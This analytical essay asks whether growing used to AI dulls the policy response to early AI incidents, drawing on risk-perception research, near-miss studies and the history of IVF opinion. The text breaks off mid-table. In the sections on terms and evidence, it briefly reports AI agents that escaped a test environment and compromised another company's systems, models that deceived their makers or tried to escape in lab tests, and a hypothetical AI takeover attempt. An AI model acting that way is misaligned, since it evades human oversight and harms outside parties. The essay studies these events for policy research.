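# Does Getting Used to AI Make Its Early Incidents Less Likely to Change Policy?

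## What the question is and the terms it uses

Many people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) expect a limited disaster to come before a large one, and they hope it will push governments to act in time. They call the smaller disaster a warning shot. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site popular with people who study catastrophic risks), describes the hope as "We'll have some sort of warning shot and politicians will wake up," then gives reasons to doubt it.

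One reason is that people may be too used to AI by then to react. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. News of the deaths comes out one hospital at a time. Hospitals blame a power cut or a bad firmware update, and much of the public has moved on before investigators find the cause. When a similar story breaks later, Elmore writes, audiences "will worry less, because they've heard that before." Confusion over the cause would weaken the response to an incident with any technology, new or old. The claim that people get used to such news is separate and harder to test.

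That claim rests on a wider pattern in which people often fear a technology before anyone has used it and judge it differently once it is part of daily life. If AI follows this pattern, people will have lived with it for years by the time of the first grave accident and may react calmly. Whether they would, and whether a calm reaction would lead to weaker laws, are empirical questions.

### The terms

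First deployment is the first time anyone uses a technology on or with the public, rather than testing or discussing it. A driverless taxi reaches first deployment when it picks up its first ordinary passenger, however many miles it has driven on a closed track. For in vitro fertilization (IVF), the fertilization of an egg outside the body, the public landmark was the birth of the first "test-tube baby" in 1978. Stapleton (2017), in *Will CRISPR fears fade with familiarity?*, observes that public reaction has grown more subdued since then as the techniques have grown more powerful.

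Perceived risk is how dangerous people judge something to be, which may differ from how dangerous it actually is. For example, a traveller may doze in the car to the airport and grip the armrest at take-off, even though the drive is more dangerous than the flight.

Normalization of risk perception is a fall in perceived risk that comes from familiarity rather than from evidence that the technology has become safer. Someone who moves into a house below a dam may worry at first and stop worrying within a year, though the dam has not changed. A year without a failure is only weak evidence that the dam is safe. Suppose the newcomer thinks the dam is equally likely to have a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year. One year without a failure should raise the probability of the lower risk from 50% to just over 50%, and a hundred such years should raise it to about 73%. Feeling safer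 is justified only as far as such evidence supports it. When harms are frequent and small, people learn the risk quickly from experience, so those who relax after a year of use may be right. When harms are rare and large, people learn the risk slowly, and even more slowly if the technology keeps changing, as it does when AI companies replace their models.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined a similar phrase, normalization of deviance, for something that happens within organizations. Vaughan's publisher, the University of Chicago Press, describes it as a drift in which people slowly reclassify "not okay" circumstances as "okay". Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, in Columbia Magazine, recounts how engineers kept patching a fault in the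 rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets. Because the shuttle kept coming back, NASA came to see the fault as an acceptable risk. The engineers advised against launching below 53°F, but their managers overruled them, and the temperature at lift-off was 36°F. Vaughan had expected to find that managers knowingly broke the rules, but the records showed that the organization consistently followed its own decision procedure.

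Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are prone to the same drift. One cause they list is "false assurance from prior success", which means treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. The public can make the same inference, but the consequences differ. Drift within a company makes an accident more likely, while a relaxed public may make the response to the accident weaker. Either can happen without the other. Engineers can grow careless about a machine that the public still fears, and passengers can relax on an aircraft whose mechanics remain strict.

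Barkett and colleagues concede that much of their evidence, such as companies' repeated revisions of their own safety policies, would look the same if the companies were simply learning. As a partial test, they suggest checking whether revisions follow new safety findings, which would point to learning, or a competitor's moves, which would point to normalization. A similar test for the public is whether worry about AI falls after good safety data or falls as people use AI more, whatever the data show.

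Warning shot is the hardest term to define, because most definitions include the event's effect. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, defined one as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, substantially more worried about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI destroys humanity or its future. "Substantial" meant that more than half of the relevant sceptics change their minds. Kokotajlo's example was an AI about as capable as a very smart politician that escapes, tries to take over the world and gets as far as North Korea before someone stops it. One reply under the post objected that COVID-19 would probably fail that test as a warning about pandemics, and that perhaps no event would ever pass it. Another preferred to test whether half of the researchers who make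 AI more capable stop for at least six months. The EA Forum's topic page reserves the term for a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk by raising concern, and calls anything else that raises concern, even a persuasive book, a warning sign.

A warning shot is an event, short of catastrophe, that shows a larger danger is real and could prompt action in time. The definition has to rest on the event, because if only events that alarm people counted, no warning shot could fail to alarm, and nobody could ask whether familiarity dulls the response. The essayist Gwern identified this problem in a comment that a reader quoted under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, saying that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation." Brakes that fail in an empty car park the day before a drive over the mountains are a warning shot, whether or not the driver calls a mechanic.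 So is the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which, as Barkett and colleagues note, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and compromised another company's live systems. The brake failure is also a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Gwern points out that people can take a near miss as proof either that the danger is close or that nothing bad happens.

Corrective policy is a binding rule, an enforcement action or a new institution aimed at the cause of an incident. If a car hits a child outside a school, an enforceable lower speed limit is corrective policy, but a public meeting or a firm's promise to remind its drivers to take care is not. The strict definition matters for AI because statements, hearings and voluntary pledges are easy to mistake for corrective policy.

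### The argument in four links

The claim that getting used to a technology weakens the response to its accidents has four parts:

1. Deployment makes a technology familiar.
2. Familiarity lowers perceived risk.
3. Lower perceived risk makes an incident less alarming.
4. Less alarm means less corrective policy.

The conclusion needs all four links to hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, and the four were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be about 41%. If familiarity raises fear, the conclusion reverses, and a public with years of experience of the technology would be more ready to react to an accident than a public that had only read about it.

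Deployment doesn't always make a technology familiar, because people can depend on it without noticing, as with software that screens loan applications. Evidence that deployment does increase familiarity would be repeated surveys in which more people over time say they know and have used the technology. *From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026) tracked students and others at university in this way from 2024 to 2026. Reported familiarity and experience with AI rose significantly in every group, except for familiarity among PhD students, where the sample was small. But average answers were between "agree" and "strongly agree" throughout, and universities took up AI early, so the result may not carry over to the wider public.

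The link from familiarity to lower perceived risk is the most contested. Using AI may instead show people faults they had not imagined and make them more worried. Much of the evidence that seems to support the link comes from single surveys. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), most people who did not use generative AI (systems that produce text, images and similar content) had negative opinions of its abilities and impact, while both casual and proficient users were overwhelmingly positive. This result fits the link, but it would fit equally well if people who dislike AI avoid using it. Non-users also made up only 6.5% of the sample.

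Following the same people over time gives better evidence. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) includes data on 114 people followed for more than a year. Their average self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87, while both their positive and negative attitudes toward it weakened. However, a negative attitude is not quite the same as perceived risk, and without a comparison group, other events during that time could explain some of the change.

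An experiment can separate cause from self-selection. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) tested the "familiarity hypothesis", that support for nanotechnology would grow as people learned about it. Polls had encouraged this idea because the few people who claimed to know about nanotechnology were much more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. The researchers gave members of the public balanced information and found no support for the hypothesis. Reactions depended instead on cultural cognition, the tendency to judge a risk in line with the values of one's own group. This is strong evidence against concluding from the polls that knowledge increases support, but weaker evidence about everyday use, since reading about a technology is different from living with it. Even if worry clearly fell with use, a researcher would also need accident figures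 to establish normalization, because the technology might simply have become safer.

An incident in a familiar technology might alarm people more than one in an unfamiliar technology, because they feel their trust was betrayed or because they can picture themselves as the victim. An accident's signal value is how much people think it reveals about worse accidents to come, as distinct from the harm it does itself. The clearest evidence would come from describing the same accident to people who differ only in how familiar they are with the technology, or from comparing reactions to similar accidents early and late in the technology's history.

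Anecdotes about AI are suggestive but hard to interpret. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, a web supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say that models which deceived their makers or tried to escape in laboratory tests met "a collective shrug", and predict that each later attempt will be older news. But they also offer an explanation unrelated to habit, that the attempts were rare and took place in contrived settings. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a forum discussion, cites a forecasting study in which sceptics of AI risk expected to revise their estimates only slightly even after incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. If that is right, sceptics are very hard to persuade, but this may be because of their prior view of the danger and not years of using AI, so a test of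 the third link has to hold that prior view fixed.

Regulators can act without public alarm, and alarm can fail to change policy. American authorities investigate every airplane crash in depth, though flying is routine, and Yudkowsky and Soares credit that practice with keeping fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. They also point to COVID-19, which frightened the whole world. Experts still dispute whether a laboratory leak started it, yet as of August 2025 research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely unrestricted. The political scientist John Kingdon used the term policy window for a short period in which a recognized problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. The term helps to explain such cases because alarm provides only some of the conditions a new rule needs.

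Competition is another obstacle. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rival developers racing towards artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work. Each developer compares the payoffs from leading and following. A disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and an accident that makes everyone expect a worse disaster doesn't change the pressure to go first. The exception is an accident severe enough that regulators make developers bear the cost. The result depends on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything, but it is still a reason not to treat a weak response to an AI accident as proof that the public had grown used to AI. Evidence for the fourth link has to show that alarm was low, that policy was weak, and that the low alarm was the reason, for example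 that legislators dropped a bill because voters had lost interest.

### What a few cases can show

IVF, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and ride-sharing all went from first deployment to wide use and left long records of opinion and regulation. One such case can show that a link between familiarity and policy is possible, if the order of events and the testimony of those involved fit it. A single technology that people feared more after years of use would also refute the claim that familiarity always reduces fear.

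The four cases are too few to show how often any of this happens, and choosing cases by their outcome can also mislead. Geddes (1990), in *How the cases you choose affect the answers you get*, retested the arguments of three well-regarded political science studies on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and reached different conclusions each time. Collier and Mahoney, in *Insights and Pitfalls*, add that this bias should concern researchers who study a few cases closely, even if they have no interest in generalizing. A writer who picked only technologies that people came to accept might wrongly credit familiarity for the acceptance. Including genetically modified crops, which were received differently on the two sides of the Atlantic, guards against the simplest form of this mistake.

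Any selection of well-known technologies is also biased, because it leaves out those that frightened people enough to be stopped early, before familiarity could have any effect. The four histories are not equally informative, since a technology that has had no serious accident can provide evidence on the first two links, about familiarity and fear, but not on how a public used to it would react to an accident.

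## Why experience with a technology changes how risky it seems

Cars kill far more people each year than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels more dangerous. In the 1970s, psychologists tried to explain gaps like this by asking people to rate many hazards on many scales and looking for patterns in the answers. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published the best-known of these studies in 1978. *What makes risk acceptable* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated it 35 years later. Together, the two studies give a rough picture of how Americans judged the same technologies before and after decades of living with them.

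### Dread and the unknown

The 1978 participants were members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic group, and their husbands. They judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and bicycles to pesticides, handguns and nuclear power. Some scored the items by the risk of dying and others by benefit to society. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 20 meant twice as risky or beneficial. Everyone then said whether each item's current risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer it would have to be. Last, they rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine scales, such as whether the risk was old or new and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers.

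Ratings on some of the scales rose and fell together, so Fischhoff and colleagues used factor analysis to combine the overlapping scales into two underlying factors. Unknown risk was high for hazards that seemed new, involuntary, slow to take effect and poorly understood. Dread risk was high for hazards that seemed likely to be fatal, to kill many people at once and to provoke gut-level fear. Nuclear power's scores on both factors were far from those of the other items.

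Getting used to a technology should gradually reduce the unknown dimension of its perceived risk but leave most of the dread. The technology stops being new, and scientists usually understand it better after 30 years of operation. But a reactor meltdown would be as catastrophic in the thirtieth year as in the first.

The repeat study came out roughly that way. In August 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber put the same 30 items to 83 Americans online, then dropped eight who had plainly not read the instructions. The order of the items had hardly changed. The correlation between the 1978 and 2013 rankings was 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The average ratings on the nine scales moved more:

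| Scale | Meaning of a 7 | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | involuntary | 3.24 | 2.85 |
| Timing of harm | delayed | 3.49 | 3.59 |
| Knowledge among people exposed | not known | 3.78 | 2.99 |
| Knowledge among scientists | not known | 2.98 | 2.40 |
| Control | controllable | 3.73 | 4.32 |
| Newness | old | 4.41 | 5.33 |
| Catastrophe | kills many at once | 2.50 | 3.19 |
| Dread | great dread | 2.85 | 2.84 |
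| Severity | certain to be fatal | 4.37 | 4.16 |

People in 2013 saw the same hazards as older, better understood and easier to control. Average dread had not moved at all. (The changes in timing and severity were also too small to be statistically significant.)

Nuclear power showed the same split. By 2013 it ranked tenth of the 30 items on unknown risk, but it had the highest dread rating of any item, 5.28, and its catastrophe rating of 5.97 was less than half a point below the 1978 figure. Its overall risk score was 64, second only to handguns at 77. Reactors had serious accidents between the two surveys, so this comparison can't show how opinion changes when a technology has no such accidents. Still, people can evidently come to feel that they understand a technology and continue to dread it.

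Where fear of a technology did fall, it is hard to tell how much was due to familiarity and how much to greater safety. Ratings of dread and the unknown fell more for commercial aviation than for any other form of transport, but over the same decades accidents and deaths declined while passenger numbers grew. Pesticides and spray cans came to seem less unknown after governments had tightened the rules on both. Vaccinations were familiar and had become safer and more effective since 1978, yet people rated them higher on both dread and the unknown. School and college football also rose on both, probably because of news about concussion.

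The share of judgments that an item should be safer fell from 50% to about 26%. Fox-Glassman and Weber think real improvements and growing familiarity both contributed, but they can't say how much each mattered. The League members were also a liberal, environmentally minded group who may have set a stricter standard than the 2013 sample. Both samples were small, and Fox-Glassman and Weber treat most of the shifts as qualitative.

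In 1978 people tended to want larger safety improvements in the items they rated riskier, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, neither significant. Handguns had the highest risk score, yet respondents on average wanted their risk left about where it was. They scored motor vehicles lower, at 50, but wanted them almost eight times safer. So demand for a rule can be weak even when perceived risk is high.

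### What one accident seems to reveal

Slovic used the two dimensions in a 1987 article to explain why the public reaction to an accident often depends little on how many people die. A train wreck may kill many people and cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families, because everyone knows what trains are and how they crash. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause an uproar because people see it as a sign of worse to come, which gives it a high signal value. If experience makes a technology seem less unknown, it should also lower the signal value of the technology's accidents. The argument's third link depends on this. By the same reasoning, if people still dread a technology, as they did nuclear power in 2013, its accidents may keep much of their signal value however old the technology gets.

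*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) traces what happens to such a signal after the accident. Most people hear about an accident from what the paper calls amplification stations, which include scientists, government agencies, news media, activist groups and friends. Each station passes on only part of what it receives, interprets it, and attaches values to it. The public response then has further effects, such as lower property prices, higher insurance costs, stricter regulation and suspicion of unrelated technologies. The paper's main example is the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident, which did little direct harm but sent a strong signal.

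The people and institutions that pass on information about a hazard can also weaken the signal. Kasperson and colleagues list hazards that experts had documented well and the public mostly ignored, including indoor radon, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and cancer-causing aflatoxins in peanut butter. All of these are part of everyday life, which fits the idea that familiarity dulls concern. But people may have ignored some of them for other reasons, since radon is invisible and smokers have reasons to defend their habit.

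Information about a risk can be weakened before it reaches the public. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was assessing ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain, when concern about food and groundwater was intense. The agency concentrated on those two routes, although it knew that emissions from leaded petrol were also a significant source of exposure. So journalists, politicians and the public heard about the cancer risks from food and water but not from air.

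Kasperson and colleagues call their framework "fledgling", and it describes reactions after the fact better than it predicts them. They also deny that there is a "true" risk for social processes to distort. That is hard to reconcile with their remark that weakened signals can lead people to underestimate a danger, because an estimate can only be too low relative to some benchmark. Death rates provide that benchmark for radon or smoking, but a technology that has not yet had its worst accident has none, so people have to judge from experience.

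### Learning from what usually happens

*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues) compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who had to discover them. The study used six problems, each a choice between two options, and 100 students in Haifa took part. Half of them saw a description of the prizes and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click drew one outcome from the option behind it. They could click as often as they liked before making one choice for real money, with each point worth two cents.

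One of the six problems resembles living with a hazard. Students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Of those who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned by clicking. Across the six problems, the average gap between the two groups was 36 percentage points, always in the direction Hertwig and colleagues expected if people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight.

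Part of the reason is that the students sampled so little. They clicked a median of 15 times per problem, spread over both buttons, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. This can happen in small samples even when people reason correctly. For example, a plant with a 1% chance of a serious accident each year has an 82% chance of running for 20 years without one, so most neighbours of such plants will have seen nothing go wrong in that time. The students also relied more on recent clicks. The second half of a student's clicks predicted 75% of final choices, and the first half only 59%. Since a rare event has seldom happened lately, people who rely on recent experience will underweight it even after long observation.

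Researchers still disagree about whether sampling fully explains why people underweight rare events. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that students had not drawn the rare event often enough. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, reply that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error. If Fox and Hadar are right, publishing good accident statistics should correct the public's view, but if Barron and Ursino are right, people might know the odds and still act as if the accident won't happen. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, gives some reason to expect the second outcome, since perceptions of risk depend on feelings and associations at least as much as on analysis.

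The experiment was very different from living with a real technology. Its rare events had probabilities between 2.5% and 20%, the losses were worth less than a dollar, and nobody heard about other people's losses on the news. Still, the argument about normalization tends to miss that people who learn from experience, though calm while nothing happens, do respond when something does. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had met the loss less often than expected took the gamble, while only 6 of the 13 who had met it at least as often as expected did. On this evidence alone, a long quiet period should leave the public unprepared for the first accident and then alarmed by it, at least until the memory fades.

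### Coming to terms with what is already there

People may also become more positive about something simply because it has arrived. The psychologist Kristin Laurin tested this in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) using three changes with known starting dates, so new information could hardly explain any shift in opinion within a few days.

San Francisco banned the sale of plastic water bottles on some city property in 2014. According to Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*, Laurin surveyed 29 residents the day before the ban took effect and 50 others the following week, and the later group viewed the ban more favourably. Because the groups were very small and made up of different people, the result is weak evidence by itself.

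The next study questioned the same people twice about a 2015 Ontario ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing* gives the sample as 248 smokers. They estimated how much of their smoking they did in such places, then answered again either just before or just after the ban began. Estimates stayed the same among those who answered again before the ban, but those who answered after it said they had done less of their smoking in those places than they had first reported. They had apparently revised their account of their past so that the law would seem to affect them less.

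Laurin then surveyed Americans twice before Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 and once in the three days after it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, attitudes toward the Trump presidency improved once it had begun, even among people who had wanted another candidate and people who thought Trump performed badly at the ceremony. Attitudes seemed to improve because the presidency felt more real. This was the only one of the three studies whose design and analysis Laurin registered in advance.

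None of this research measured perceived risk or concerned a technology. If the effect does extend to technologies, people should feel somewhat better about one within days of its first deployment, before they could have learned anything about its safety. That would be an especially clear case of normalized risk perception. But people rationalize whatever is in force, including rules, and Laurin concludes that polls taken before a new policy will overstate the opposition it meets afterwards. Rationalization would make people comfortable with an unregulated technology, but it would also make them comfortable with a regulation soon after it passed. It may therefore delay a response to an accident without making the response any easier to reverse.

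### Near misses

Experiments support Gwern's point that a near miss can reassure people as easily as alarm them. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about the same for a near miss as for a success, though only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

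In a later experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave all participants the same failure data but gave only some an extra paragraph about near misses. Those who read it felt safer and were more willing to choose the riskier option. Since both groups could calculate the risk from the same data, the extra paragraph had changed how the risk felt.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found a similar effect with floods: people who had information about past near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that professional risk experts and members of the public both took fewer precautions. People seemed to mistake good luck for an ability to withstand floods.

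Whether a near miss reassures people depends on how they interpret it. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes the abstract of a 2012 paper in which Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. When they see it as a disaster that almost happened, the effect reverses and they take more precautions. On PreventionWeb, a United Nations site about disaster risk, the researchers call the first kind resilient and the second vulnerable. A homeowner whose house is untouched by a hurricane is likely to feel safe. If the same storm drops a tree a metre from the bedroom, the owner may have the other trees cut down, though the house is equally undamaged.

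People also differ in whether they tend to see near misses as signs of vulnerability or of resilience. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 respondents, that measures this tendency. The scores predicted how people responded to a disaster scenario. A public with the same history may therefore divide after an incident, with each side treating the same facts as confirmation of its view.

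Economists have tested this outside the laboratory by looking at the prices of homes that a flood nearly reached, where any fall can't be due to water damage. Bakkensen, Ding and Ma review this work and cite a drop of about 8.3% for homes in Pitt County, North Carolina, after Hurricane Floyd. Buyers seem to have treated the nearby disaster as a warning. The same research finds that attention to flood risk varies over time, so the warning's effect may not last.

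### When worry stays level or rises

Few researchers have measured perceived risk in a community before an accident, since nobody knows where the next one will be. Rogers (1997) did so by luck in *The Dynamics of Risk Perception*. In the spring of 1992, telephone surveys asked residents of two Texas towns, Odessa and La Porte, how likely a significant toxic release was at the most dangerous facility in their community. On August 20 that year, lightning started a fire at a chemical plant in Odessa, and the authorities evacuated a large area. Nobody died and few people were hurt. La Porte had no accident, but it was in the middle of a long and bitter dispute over a proposed incinerator.

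In the spring of 1993, interviewers asked the same people about risk again, and 147 in Odessa and 168 in La Porte answered. In Odessa, perceived risk had not changed significantly, even among residents of the evacuated zone. People remembered their estimates changing during the day of the fire, but those estimates soon returned to near their earlier level. In La Porte, where there had been no fire and the incinerator did not exist, perceived risk rose significantly.

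Rogers attributes this to each town's experience. People who live near a working plant have seen it run normally for thousands of days, so news of one accident does little to change their view. People who hear about a proposed plant have no such experience to weigh against the protests and hostile articles. This could also explain why people far from a hazardous facility often worry more than its neighbours do, although neighbours may also worry less because they depend on it for work.

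The Odessa result is the closest thing here to direct evidence for the argument's third link, since an accident at a familiar facility caused no lasting alarm. La Porte is evidence against a simple version of the second link, because years of exposure to a controversy made people more afraid. Both results are weak evidence because each comes from a single town. Rogers gives other reasons why Odessa stayed calm. Lightning made the fire look like an act of God, the evacuation worked, and the fire did not follow a series of earlier accidents. A fire that killed 20 people might have changed opinion in Odessa no matter how long the plant had been there.

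Rogers also summarizes work by Loewenstein and Mather (1990), who compared public concern about nine social problems with measures of each problem's severity over time. Concern followed severity fairly closely. They found no sign of short-term adaptation, in which people notice a problem at first and then stop caring while it stays just as bad. When a problem grew worse, concern rose slowly and did not overshoot.

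That is a real objection to the idea that people simply get used to danger, but it applies best to problems that do enough harm every year to produce a series of figures. A technology whose main danger is a rare catastrophe may cause no measured harm for decades, and concern that tracked the figures would also be close to zero. Concern also adjusts slowly, so by the time it has caught up with a run of accidents, legislators may have turned to other issues.

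### How much reassurance a quiet record justifies

If a public that has lived with a technology for 40 years reacts less to an accident than a public that has just met it, the calmer reaction might be a mistake or it might be correct. A simple model from statistics helps to tell which. It assumes that accidents happen at random at some steady average rate per year, which nobody knows. A Gamma(a, b) distribution represents an uncertain belief about that rate. Roughly, it is the belief of someone who has already watched for b years and seen a accidents. After T more years with k accidents, the expected number of accidents per year is

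(a + k) / (b + T).

If a = 1 and b = 10, the starting estimate is 1/10, or one accident per decade. An immediate accident raises the estimate to 2/10. If 40 years pass without an accident, the estimate falls to 1/50, and an accident then raises it to 2/50.

| Quiet years counted | Accidents expected per year, before | After one accident | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
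| 4 (40 years at one-tenth weight) | 0.071 | 0.143 | 0.071 |

The accident doubles the estimate in every row because it raises the count from one to two. The absolute rise, which is one way to measure signal value, is 1/(b + T), and it is one-fifth as large after 40 quiet years as after none. By this measure, an accident in a long-established technology should provide less information than the same accident in a new one, so a weaker response can be reasonable. A legislator deciding whether a costly rule is worth having needs the absolute figure. Over the next decade, the person with no quiet years expects two accidents, and the person with 40 expects 0.4.

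All of this assumes that the technology stayed the same through the quiet years. Suppose engineers have replaced the old system with a new design under the same name, and each old year is only a tenth as informative about the new system. The 40 years then count as four, and the accident raises the estimate from 0.071 to 0.143. Someone who still counts all 40 years will put the risk after the accident at 0.04, less than a third of the better estimate. One-tenth is arbitrary, and the right weight depends on how much the new system resembles the old. It should be close to one for a bridge that carries the same traffic every year, and much lower for software that its maker rebuilds every few months. Ten quiet years with a thousand users are also weak evidence about the risk in a year with a hundred million.

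The model also casts doubt on part of Rogers's explanation for Odessa, because it counts an accident as one event however long it lasts. Rogers compares the length of the fire, about 10 hours, with the 5,840 waking hours in a resident's year, and concludes that the quiet time outweighs the accident. In the model, the fire should have doubled the estimate of a resident who began with a = 1 and b = 10 and had lived there for one year, from 1/11 to 2/11. For opinion to stay level, residents must have held a firmer belief to begin with. Someone with a = 20 and b = 100, who already expected a fire every five years, would move only from 0.198 to 0.208. Perhaps the people of Odessa, an oil town, already expected fires.

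The same calculation can include near misses. Imagine that a quarter of all dangerous incidents at a plant turn into accidents and the rest end harmlessly by luck. In 40 years the plant has eight incidents and all of them end harmlessly, which has about a 10% chance. A person who counts only accidents will estimate the accident rate at 0.02 per year, as before. A person who counts the incidents starts from the equivalent belief about incidents, Gamma(1, 2.5), and arrives at 9/42.5, or about 0.21 incidents per year. A quarter of that is 0.053 accidents per year, more than two and a half times the other estimate. The person who ignores the incidents is therefore too reassured by the same 40 years without an accident.

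## IVF: public opinion before and after the first birth

IVF is the usual example of a technology that frightened the public until it arrived. Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* gives the common version of the story. In 1969, most Americans told pollsters that making test-tube babies was against God's will. Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born healthy in Oldham, England, on 25 July 1978, and within weeks most Americans approved. The article's author, Ronald Bailey, expects opinion on genetically enhancing children to change in the same way. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group wary of such uses of genetics, replies that people who tell this story are rewriting history, because the public first reacted to Louise Brown with fascination and approval.

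### Who was afraid, and of what

Most of the early criticism came from professionals. The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering* (1972), a report for a House subcommittee, found that the loudest objections came from biomedical researchers, ethicists and philosophers, and that the public had not yet objected in any concerted way. It also described a public reaction to each new advance that bordered on fear. The sociologist Bernard Barber similarly told the federal panel reviewing IVF research that concern had stayed within small, knowledgeable elites, in testimony printed in the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979). The *Hastings Center Report*, a leading bioethics journal, had published no articles on human IVF in eight years.

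The bioethicist Leon Kass made the most careful case against going ahead with IVF, in a 1971 medical journal article that the Congressional Research Service reprinted. Mice and rabbits born after embryo transfer had shown no gross deformities, but nobody had looked systematically for subtler harm or made the procedure work in monkeys. Even the birth of healthy monkeys would not rule out mental disability in humans. He argued that doctors would therefore learn the risk only by producing children, who could not consent. Kass asked the profession for a moratorium until someone could show that the procedure was safe, and warned of the likely public reaction if the first test-tube baby turned out to be "a monster".

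Proof of safety would not have answered all of Kass's objections. He saw laboratory fertilization as a long step towards full laboratory control of reproduction, including cloning and pregnancy outside the body. Barber listed other fears people had by 1978, such as wombs for hire, commercial egg banks and the loss of all surprise in having a baby. The Catholic Church opposed IVF on separate grounds, which Christianity Today's *HEW Ethics Advisory Board* (1979) traces to Pope Pius XII's arguments against unnatural forms of conception.

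LeRoy Walters surveyed the ethical literature for the Board and ranked twelve issues by how often writers raised them. Risk to the child came first, ahead of the moral status of the embryo. Whether laboratory reproduction was unnatural came ninth.

### What the polls can prove

In a 1969 Harris poll, more than half of American adults thought that IVF, artificial insemination and surrogate motherhood were against God's will and would encourage promiscuity. This account of the poll comes from Robin Marantz Henig's history *Pandora's Baby*, as reported in Juliana Weber's review of the same title.

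According to Kiefer in *Gallup Brain*, Gallup interviewed 2,684 adults from 4 to 7 August 1978, within two weeks of the birth. Of these, 93% had heard about the baby, 60% favoured the procedure, 28% opposed it (Gallup's original table has 27%), and 53% said they would use it if they could not otherwise have a child. Before asking which view was closer to the respondent's own, the interviewers explained that some people opposed the operation as "not natural", while others favoured it because it let a husband and wife have a child when they otherwise couldn't.

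The 1969 and 1978 polls asked quite different questions, although Weber's review treats the second as a repeat of the first. Gallup's 1978 question did not mention God, promiscuity or surrogacy, and it named a sympathetic beneficiary. A person can also think something is against God's will and still be willing to let a childless couple do it. In Gallup's sample, 56% of Catholics favoured the operation, although their Church had called it illicit.

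The closest follow-up by the same firm is a Harris survey of 1,501 women on 4 to 6 August 1978, which the Ethics Advisory Board also printed. It found 52% in favour, 24% against and 24% unsure, compared with 61%, 29% and 10% among the women in Gallup's sample. Both firms polled American women in the same few days, so the nine-point gap in approval is probably largely due to how the interviewers put the question. The 1969 question differed from both of these much more than they differed from each other.

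Measuring how many people changed their minds would require asking similar samples the same question before and after July 1978, and the polls cited for the reversal did not do this. Opinion may well have improved. But if Barber was right that few people outside the professions had thought about IVF before the summer of 1978, many of them were forming a view for the first time. Familiarity with the technology also can't explain their approval, because Louise Brown was the only IVF baby anyone had seen when Gallup polled them.

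People could approve of IVF and still doubt its safety. In the Harris survey, 63% of women would have prohibited the procedure until further testing settled its effect on birth defects, and only 24% wanted it available immediately. Most (85%) would allow it for married couples who could not otherwise have children, but only 22% would allow it for single women who could not.

Australia has a better series. Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues (2003), in *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*, report 14 national surveys from 1981 to 2001, each of about 1,000 people, which asked whether respondents approved of IVF for married couples who could not have children. Approval was already 77% in 1981. It fell by eight points the following year, perhaps because of publicity about discarded embryos, and reached 86% in 2001. Pollsters also asked about newer uses:

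| Use of IVF or donor sperm | Earlier survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
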